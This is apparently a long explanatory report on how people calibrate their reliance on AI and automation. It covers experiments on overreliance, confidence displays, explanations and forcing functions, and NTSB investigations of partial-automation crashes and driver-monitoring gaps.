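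The method measures each part of the loss by adding another ideal decision-maker, who must follow the program exactly as often as the real person did. Following it in only 39 cases, this decision-maker would get 59 right instead of 60. The dermatologist therefore lost 1 correct answer by following the program slightly too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 22 by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the most that combining person and program could gain over the better of them alone, here 60 − 40 = 20. Her reliance loss is 0.05 and her discrimination loss 1.10. Their sum is more than 1, which means that she and the program together did worse than the program alone.

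The simplest score is the number of right answers, but the method works with any payoff. A hospital can therefore count a missed melanoma as far worse than a needless biopsy, as the override rule requires. Following the system too often then counts as a serious problem only if it leads to serious losses.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Warning participants to trust the AI less would have helped little, because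 they needed a way to tell which of its answers were wrong.

In another experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by considering their answers as well as the AI's. No training or display could have made participants and the AI together much better than the AI alone, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can complement each other.

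The ideal decision-maker can set too high a standard. No one can always tell from a photograph whether a mole is dangerous, so some of the dermatologist's 22 lost answers may have been unavoidable. Guo and colleagues' main analysis has the same bias because they assume the ideal decision-maker could have known each case's outcome. They repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases together, and reached the same conclusions.

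### Alarms and silence

A person using an alarm can trust its warnings, its silence, or both. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer called acting on a warning "compliance" and carrying on as normal when there is no warning "reliance", which is narrower than the word's usual meaning. People who get false alarms learn that warnings are often wrong, so false alarms should mainly reduce compliance. Missed hazards should mainly reduce reliance, because people learn to keep checking for themselves.

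The distinction matters for measurement because the right level of trust can differ between an alarm's warnings and its silence. The alarm in the earlier example was usually wrong when it sounded but almost never when it stayed silent. A driver responds sensibly if she glances up at each warning without braking hard and doesn't search for hazards in between. A single questionnaire rating of her trust in the alarm would misdescribe her trust in either its warnings or its silence.

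People's responses to an aid's alarms and to its silence are not fully independent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave 32 people a tracking task while an automated aid watched for system failures. An aid that missed failures seemed to reduce only people's reliance on its silence. An aid that gave false alarms reduced both that reliance and their response to its alarms, and it hurt overall performance more. People who have learned that an aid gives false alarms may conclude that it is unreliable in general and start checking during its silences too, even if it never misses a failure.

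### How trust changes with experience

In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Trust fell when faults appeared and recovered gradually. In later experiments, people tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability to do the job by hand. An operator may therefore stop using an automatic controller because her own skill has improved, and a study that doesn't also measure self-confidence could mistake this for a loss of trust.

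Trust in automated cars also tends to recover after a failure. In a driving simulator at Ulm University, 31 people rode in a car with conditional automation and played Tetris between manoeuvres. Among those whose car worked perfectly, average trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72 on a seven-point scale. For the others, a malfunction halfway through made the car slow down and stop at the side of the road. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after the next overtaking manoeuvre. The first request for the driver to take over caused a smaller, temporary drop. Trust fell again after a second request and had not recovered when the experiment ended shortly afterwards.

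A second experiment, with 47 people, tested the effect of preparation. Some participants learned beforehand that reflections could confuse the sensors, and practised for it. After a malfunction, their average trust fell only from 5.75 to 5.67, while unprepared participants' trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13. The groups were small, with 11 or 12 people each. The malfunction also put nobody in danger, and a near-crash might have had a more lasting effect.

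It is hard to say whether a quick recovery of trust is good, because that depends on why the car malfunctioned. Trust ought to return after a fluke, but if the malfunction exposed a weakness that is still there, drivers again trust the car as much as before even though it is no safer.

Long use of a system does not ensure that a driver's trust matches its performance. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, on the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. They had read about the system's limitations in the manual, but tended to forget those they never encountered while driving. The paper concludes that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met,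 because someone who has driven a thousand kilometres on clear motorway has not learned how the system handles roadworks.

Trust can rise without becoming better calibrated. *From Overtrust to Distrust* reports a simulator experiment in which 26 young drivers went through four takeover requests. By the third request, trust had risen by 1.37 points on a seven-point scale among those with low initial trust, and by 0.69 among those with high initial trust. The paper interprets this as calibration, but the car was equally reliable throughout, so the experiment couldn't show whether trust would have fallen if the car had become less reliable. Regression to the mean may also explain some of the difference between the groups, because people who happen to give an unusually low first rating tend to give a higher one next time.

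The same study detected no change in how quickly drivers took over, although they got better at a tablet game they played while the car drove. But it had too few participants to rule out that drivers had become almost half a second slower by the fourth request to take over. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 14 metres in that time.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Trust in an algorithm can fall too far after a mistake. In experiments on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business-school applicants would do as students. Participants then chose whether to be paid according to an algorithm's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including some errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

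Every forecaster makes errors, so seeing an algorithm make some is a reason to choose a person instead only if the person makes fewer or less serious errors. These participants had evidence that the person did worse, and giving up the algorithm cost them money. In later experiments by the same researchers, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing small overrides may therefore keep people from rejecting a system altogether, although each adjustment can make a good forecast worse.

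Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Their participants made an estimate, received advice and gave a final answer. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, or the "weight of advice". If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 70 kilograms, hears 80 and settles on 76, the weight of advice is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experts in national security gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and this made their answers less accurate.

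The two sets of findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not seen the algorithm's errors were also fairly willing to choose it. A survey of staff who have not yet used a system may therefore overstate how readily they will follow it after they first see it make a mistake.

The kind of decision may also matter. Matej Hrkalovic et al. (2026) describe the evidence on social decisions, such as choosing a collaborator, as limited and mixed, with some studies finding that people rely on AI less than on a human adviser.

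## Helping people spot the system's mistakes

To help people tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones, a designer can show how confident the system is, explain its answers, make people think before they see its answer, or let them practise with a system that fails. Warning people to trust the system less does not help them tell the difference. Each of the four aids can also make people reject correct answers or accept wrong ones more readily, so a designer has to consider the harm as well as the benefit.

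### Showing how confident the system is

Many AI systems calculate a probability for each possible answer, and a designer can display the probability of the chosen answer as a confidence score. A score of 80% is useful only if the system is right in about 80% of the cases where it shows that score. To check, an organisation could take 500 past cases with scores near 80% and count the correct answers. If only 300 are correct, the system is right 60% of the time, and staff who believe the score will override it too rarely. An override is worthwhile at 80% if wrongly following the system does more than four times as much harm as wrongly overriding it, but at 60% it is worthwhile if the harm is more than one and a half times as great. Both thresholds are lower if a competent person disagrees with the system.

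Neural networks often produce misleading confidence scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had this problem with a program that judged whether reviews were positive or negative, so they used a separate set of reviews to correct its scores.

Scores also have to differ between cases. A system that is right 80% of the time could show 80% every time, which would be accurate but wouldn't help people decide which cases to check. Bansal and colleagues' corrected scores were much more informative. The program misjudged 8 of 50 beer reviews, and someone who checked only the 25 reviews with the lowest scores would have seen 7 of those mistakes.

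She would have missed the eighth because its high score gave her no reason to check it. A score reflects only the information the system has, so it cannot account for a missing fact like the professor's broken leg. If people focus on low scores, they may catch fewer of the mistakes with high scores than they would if no scores were displayed.

Even accurate confidence scores may not improve decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half of them saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people. These participants used the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others used it about equally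 often at every confidence level. The scores helped participants judge when to trust the AI, but their final predictions were no more accurate than those of the other group.

When the AI was confident, participants mostly agreed with it already, so they had little to gain by switching to its prediction. On their own they were right 65% of the time, against 75% for the AI, and they were less accurate than it at every level of confidence, even when it was unsure. Some participants also knew the marital status of the person in question, which their version of the AI did not use, but this made no significant difference. A low confidence score helps only if the user has something better to rely on, such as another test, a colleague's opinion or their own expertise.

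A driver can usually check the automation by looking at the road. Helldin and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator a seven-bar display of how uncertain the automation was. Those drivers took over faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time on other things. The display probably helped by showing them when they needed to watch. In another simulator experiment, reported in *Automation Transparency*, drivers also adjusted their behaviour to the level of uncertainty and took over more safely. However, the visual display increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks because they had to keep checking it. Such displays also depend on the car recognising its own uncertainty. If it mistakes an old lane marking for the current one, it may show high confidence while steering towards a barrier.

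### Explanations people can check

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people see where a system's reasoning went wrong. Their 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews or answered law-school test questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions.

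On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and score were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlights supporting its answer were right 88% of the time, so the explanation didn't help. On the beer reviews and test questions, such explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people agreed with it more either way. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were obvious and participants had learned to distrust it.

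The researchers also tried showing people the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who rejects a wrong answer to a four-option question still has to find the right one among the other three.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suspected that people ignore explanations that take too much effort to check. They asked participants to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI that picked the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the exit it chose, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

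People who saw the highlighted path followed wrong answers less often on the largest maze, a 50-by-50 grid. The path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help at any size, because people still had to trace them through the maze. People also followed fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent, which suggests that overreliance is partly a decision about whether checking is worth the effort.

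The two sets of results are compatible. An explanation reduces overreliance if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task and exposes a flaw when the answer is wrong. A line through a wall meets both conditions, but a plausible argument for a wrong test answer meets neither, since judging it takes about as much thought as the question itself. If a tenant asks a program whether her lease allows a lodger, a paragraph of reasoning gives her more to read, but a reference to clause 14 lets her look up the answer in a few seconds.

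Mazes are an unusually favourable test because every wrong path crosses a wall, whereas the explanation for a wrong diagnosis may have no visible flaw. In one version of the maze experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people shown this version followed a wrong answer. But designers can rarely copy this solution, because software that can detect when a path crosses a wall should discard that path and look for another.

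### Making people think first

Designers can also try to make people think harder about the advice by using "cognitive forcing functions", which are steps that interrupt a quick judgement, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with an AI that suggested healthier versions of meals. Some of their 199 participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. In the comparison designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

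Participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and the AI got this wrong in a quarter of the meals. In those cases, people followed it 64% of the time when they saw its suggestion at once and 48% of the time with a forcing function. The forcing function also raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. People with no AI were right 49% of the time, so wrong advice still lowered accuracy a lot.

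Over all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing functions and 56% without. These averages imply that, in every 100 meals, forcing functions produced about 5 more right answers where the AI was wrong and about 4 fewer where it was right. On this evidence, forcing functions mostly replace missed overrides with harmful ones, although *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the approach as improving decisions but reducing usability. The trade is good when wrongly following the system does more harm than wrongly overriding it.

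Forcing functions reduced user satisfaction less than the paper's summary suggests. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. But average trust was 3.72 out of 5 with forcing functions and 3.91 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in how much people wanted to use the system could also be due to chance. People found the forcing functions more complex. The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy demanding mental work chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing functions and 2% without. For everyone else, the increase from 3% to 6% with forcing functions could be due to chance.

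The three forcing functions worked about equally well, so a designer can choose the one that fits the job. A 30-second wait might be acceptable in a clinic but not in a moving car. Fogliato and colleagues' re-arrest experiment is another reason not to expect a large overall gain from having people answer first.

Asking for information demands less of people, and Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) tested this in a driving simulator in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*. A small robot told 30 drivers when to take over from a car with conditional automation. On the first drive it gave its reasons unprompted, and on the second it gave them only if the driver asked. For half the drivers, a third of the robot's information was false. When the reasons came unprompted, these drivers followed its requests as often as the others did, but they followed them less often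 when they had to ask.

Taylor and colleagues concluded, on thin evidence, that unprompted explanations had kept drivers from noticing that the robot was unreliable. Everyone had the on-demand version second, after a whole drive in which to notice false statements, and drivers refused only 9 of the experiment's 240 requests. Refusing was not necessarily wise either, because ignoring a message with a false detail can still be dangerous. Nine of the 30 drivers never asked for more information, and 18 preferred to hear the reasons unprompted. Some pointed out that asking could be dangerous when they had little time to take over.

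### Practising with failures

People can also learn about a system's mistakes by experiencing them in training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the aid missed, while the others only heard that it might fail. Those who had experienced the misses later monitored the plant more carefully when no alarm sounded, and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and accepted wrong ones just as often.

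The trainees had learned about the kind of failure they had practised. In a related experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed trainees to rare failures of a diagnostic aid. The trainees then checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but this did not reliably prevent commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. Training should therefore include both missed faults and wrong advice. It should also make clear how rare these failures are in normal use, so that it doesn't cause algorithm aversion.

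*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes more pessimistically that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The fall in omission errors suggests that training can at least reduce that part of the problem, but a study of 24 people in a simulated plant is weak evidence either way.

### Newer experiments

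Language models give fluent reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones, which can make their mistakes hard to spot. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. These results fit the pattern from the mazes, because a source lets readers check the answer and a contradiction is a visible flaw.

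Other aids have done less well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment in which 400 people used a language model to help them answer logic questions and estimate quantities from images. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of low-confidence words in the model's answers, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but people generally became no better at choosing when to rely on the model. In some conditions they felt more confident after choosing badly.

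In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers and 48.8% after seeing its explanations, although their confidence had risen. They would probably have done better by always following the AI, so an aid that made them more sceptical could have lowered their accuracy.

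These experiments strengthen the case for making answers easy to check and against adding persuasive explanations, but they do not change the ranking of the aids. The table lists the most promising aid first. The order is a judgement, since no experiment has compared all the aids.

| Aid | Error it reduces | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations or sources that are quick to check | Following wrong answers | Only works if checking exposes the mistake | Moderate: large experiments, but mostly on mazes and question answering |
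| Accurate confidence scores | Following the system when it is unsure | Confident mistakes may get less attention | Good for calibrating trust, weak for better decisions; promising in driving simulators |
| Answering first, waiting or asking | Following wrong advice | More rejection of good advice; more time and complexity | Moderate: fewer wrong answers followed, but no overall gain in accuracy |
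| Practice with failures | Overlooking what the system misses | Training time; people may still accept wrong advice | Weak: small simulator experiments |
| Explanations that only argue for the answer | None reliably | More agreement with wrong answers | Fairly strong evidence against them, including with language models |

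## Supervising a car that steers and brakes by itself

Confidence displays and practice can help a driver recognise a failure, but under partial automation she still has to notice, without a prompt, when the car doesn't respond to something it should. The car cannot warn her about an obstacle it has not detected, so the dashboard looks the same as it does on an empty road.

A driver without automation who sees a stopped car ahead brakes, but a Level 2 driver must also judge whether her car will brake by itself and act in time if it won't. She has to stay ready through long stretches when nothing goes wrong, and people are bad at noticing rare hazards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, cites two laboratory experiments on this in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary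 Vehicles* (2026). When half of the short driving clips contained a hazard, people usually recognised it from less than half a second of footage. When only 1% did, they missed 57% of the hazards after a brief viewing, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

The NTSB's report covers two crashes in early 2024. In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle on a motorway at night. The cars' records show no braking or evasive steering by the driver or the system before either impact.

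On 24 February, at 9.48 p.m., a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston along Interstate 10 in San Antonio. His Ford was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h), 5 mph over the limit, when it hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane, and the Honda's driver died. About 5 to 15 seconds earlier, another motorist had changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of about 400 metres, so the Ford driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds before the crash. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He had been following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen.

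The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas law presumes impairment. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the Ford driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, likely by the navigation system, and relied too much on the automation. The Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the road also contributed.

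Eight days later, at 3.16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was travelling in a Ford at 72 mph (116 km/h) through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved clear of them, then lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford struck the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stationary cars, one of whom had been standing in the road and the other getting out of his car, died.

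The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. An image from two seconds before the impact shows her holding what looks like a phone. Her speed also gave her less time to react. The road gave a clear view of about 160 metres, a distance a car covers in 5 seconds at 71 mph but nearly 8 seconds at 45 mph, although the Genesis may have blocked part of the view. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distracted, likely by her phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. Her speeding contributed, and so did Ford's design, which let BlueCruise run at that speed in a work zone. Prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the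 influence, and in March 2026 Newsday reported that the case had no trial date.

Neither car was faulty in the ordinary sense. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have detected but never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stationary car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in both cars, but it acts only when it detects a hazard with high confidence. The Philadelphia car first detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest possible confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this type to brake at high speed in the dark for a stationary car.

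Ford had in effect reduced false alarms by letting the system miss more hazards, and it relied on the driver to catch them. Drivers cannot learn from the owner's manual that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph. The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash, and the San Antonio driver's car had covered almost 12,000 miles. But a driver could know BlueCruise well and still be unaware of this limit.

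Bainbridge advised that a process that fails within seconds needs an automatic response. A US rule moves in that direction. From September 2029, most new cars must have emergency braking that prevents any collision with a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and that activates at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if such a system had begun braking 45 metres before the obstacle, a car travelling at 74 mph would have hit it at about 39 mph. By one estimate, the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

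### How the driver monitoring missed both drivers

Both cars had a driver monitoring system, a camera on the steering column that tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for 5 seconds, the system warns her. If she keeps looking away, the warnings become more urgent, and eventually the car slows down or stops.

Any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this for the whole journey without getting a warning. She would spend 96% of her time looking away from the road, and at 75 mph the car would travel 160 metres each time she looked away.

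The San Antonio driver's glances were less extreme but had the same effect. The system warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last 5 seconds, he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the timer, and the system classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

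He would not have broken a limit on single glances either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, advises designers of in-car devices that no single look away from the road should exceed 2 seconds, and none of his last three did. But a glance back at the road does little good if it is too short. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds away just as drivers looked up from a task inside the car. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond, and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and never crashed. In his last 5 seconds, the San Antonio driver looked at the road for less time in total than either group took to respond.

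The Philadelphia driver's eyes pointed forward throughout the last 5 seconds, so the system classed her as attentive with high confidence. The camera covered her face but not the space between the top of the steering wheel and the windscreen. Investigators put another driver in the same position and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system recorded him as looking at the windscreen whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The NTSB never obtained the woman's phone, so it could not establish what she was doing with it, but the test showed that she could have used it without getting a warning.

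The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, already requires more capable driver monitoring for its top scores than Ford's system could provide.

| Driver's behaviour | Ford's system in the two cars | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No warning; a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer | Detection after 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds; only a 2-second look at the road resets the count |
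| Holding a phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detection required |

A system that met the second requirement might have warned the San Antonio driver again before he hit the Honda. But the records have gaps, and if he looked at the road for two seconds during one of them, the count would have reset.

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but European Union law has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no such requirement. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tests how accurately the camera tracks the eyes and head, whether the system detects a driver holding a phone-shaped object, and whether it mistakes a weight attached to the steering wheel for the driver's hands. The IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably compared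 with other makers' systems, so rating well against competitors does not mean that a system will detect a distracted driver.

### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB asked Ford to make its driver-monitoring system add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, detect when a driver is looking at a phone instead of the road, and give warnings sooner. It also asked Ford to restrict speeding and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, since drivers can currently switch it off. Ford's speed-limiting cruise control is optional with BlueCruise and lets drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit. The recommendations apply only to new vehicles, not to cars already on the road.

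The NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, and asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for how carmakers design these systems. The NTSB can only recommend such changes. In 2020, after an earlier crash, it had asked NHTSA to develop standards for driver monitoring. By March 2026, NHTSA had done research but had not proposed a rule.

Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would seriously consider the recommendations. The first point is true, but it doesn't answer the NTSB's main criticism, because Ford had designed the timer to reset after 0.2 seconds.

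### Mountain View and Tempe

Two crashes in March 2018 had already shown how badly people supervise automated driving. In Mountain View, California, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, steered out of its lane and hit a barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver, who had been playing a game on his phone. The NTSB blamed Autopilot's limits and the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system, and said Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed.

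That car had no camera to track the driver's eyes. To monitor his attention, it measured the force of his hands on the steering wheel, which shows little about where he is looking and may not even show that he is holding the wheel. In an earlier fatal crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes but had detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds. The NTSB acknowledged that Ford's camera was an improvement on this method.

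The other crash, in Tempe, Arizona, happened five days before the one in Mountain View. A self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber employed the safety driver behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip and looked up only about a second before the impact. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her or predicted her path.

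Motivation and clear instructions may not make a paid supervisor much more vigilant than a private motorist. The Tempe driver was paid to watch the road and her employer forbade phone use, although she also had to monitor diagnostic messages on a screen in the car. One case cannot show how paid supervisors usually perform, but hers fits the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited.

An employer has options that a carmaker lacks. Uber could have reviewed recordings of its drivers but rarely did, and it had earlier stopped putting a second person in each car. The NTSB named Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors.

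### Watching the road and still crashing

Better monitoring would not prevent every crash of this kind, because a driver can see an obstacle and still leave the car to deal with it. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people drive on a test track for about half an hour with automation that worked well. The drivers then met a stationary car or a large bag that the automation did not respond to. The researchers had told them that the system had limits and that they were responsible for supervising it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

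These drivers were attentive in every way that a camera can measure, but they were wrong about what the car would do. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h usually starts braking 150 metres from a stationary vehicle. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then 75 metres to stop, she has to start reacting at least 125 metres away. She therefore has only 25 metres, or three-quarters of a second, to notice that the car is not braking as usual. If she waits a full second to see whether it will brake, she will hit the vehicle.

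The override rule suggests that she should brake without waiting to see whether the car will. Even if she is 99% sure that it will stop by itself, braking is worthwhile if a collision is more than 99 times as bad as braking needlessly, as it plainly is at that speed unless another car is close behind. But a driver who has watched the car stop a thousand times has learned to wait. The experiment used a test track and a staged failure, so 28% is not an estimate of how often this happens on real roads. The experiment does show that telling drivers about a system's limits and checking their eyes and hands may not be enough.

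The NTSB therefore also wants systems designed to keep drivers involved. One method is to let the driver steer alongside the car. In research it cites, a system that yielded more easily to the driver's hands kept the car less precisely centred in the lane, but drivers stayed more engaged because they could feel its imperfections. This works only in systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise lets drivers make small steering corrections but doesn't require them to in hands-free mode, and neither driver was making any before the crashes.

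### How drivers use these systems

Studies of ordinary driving suggest that the inattention in these crashes is common. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that Tesla drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on than when they drove themselves. IIHS studies found that drivers spent more time handling phones and in-car screens when partial automation was on. One of these studies compared two systems from the same maker. Drivers did this considerably more with the newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, so improving the automation may make supervision worse.

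Part of the difference may reflect where people use these systems. Drivers turn them on where driving is easy, and they might look away more on a quiet motorway even when steering and braking themselves. But drivers' expectations also differ between systems, and road conditions would not easily explain that. In an IIHS survey of owners of three makes of car, the share who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the make, although all three systems required constant supervision. Owners who were more comfortable treating their system this way also reported doing more things other than driving.

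Warnings change drivers' behaviour, though perhaps not as designers intend. Mueller and colleagues (2025), also at the IIHS, studied drivers whose system required hands on the wheel. These drivers got a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. The IIHS reported that fewer warnings escalated as the weeks went by because drivers had learned how soon they had to respond. A carmaker that looked only at escalated warnings might mistake quicker touches of the wheel for greater attention.

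### Do these systems prevent crashes?

Carmakers argue that the benefits outweigh such lapses. Tesla, for example, reports that cars using Autopilot travel several times as far between crashes as the average American car. Investigations of fatal crashes can't refute the carmakers' argument, because no one investigates cases where a system braked in time.

The comparison can be very misleading. Suppose that cars crash once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles on other roads, and that a system used only on motorways prevents no crashes. Cars using it will crash once every 2 million miles, while a driver who splits her mileage equally between the two kinds of road will crash once every 800,000 miles. The system will therefore appear to make driving two and a half times as safe. Tesla's cars are also newer than average, and drivers can take over just before driving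 gets difficult, which leaves the hardest miles out of the system's record.

A fairer test is to compare similar cars with and without partial automation. Cicchino (2024), at the IIHS, did this for Nissan and BMW models, some with partial automation and others with only features such as collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. The cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. Several other studies have found that emergency braking and collision warnings reduce crashes, but a car doesn't need to steer itself to have them. The IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience and does not add to safety.

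The cars in that study date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. The study also compared cars that had the feature with cars that didn't, whether or not the drivers used it. If owners switched it on for 10% of their miles and it prevented a fifth of the crashes in those miles, their overall crash rate would fall by only about 2%. A change that small would be hard to detect in either direction. The evidence therefore gives no good reason to think partial automation prevents crashes, but it doesn't show that the feature causes more of them either.

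Official crash reports cannot settle the question. Since 2021, NHTSA has required makers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine other makers fewer than 10 each. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars send automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. A maker therefore looks safer in these reports if it doesn't find out about its crashes. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make companies report the miles driven with these systems on, which are needed to calculate a crash rate, but NHTSA never did.

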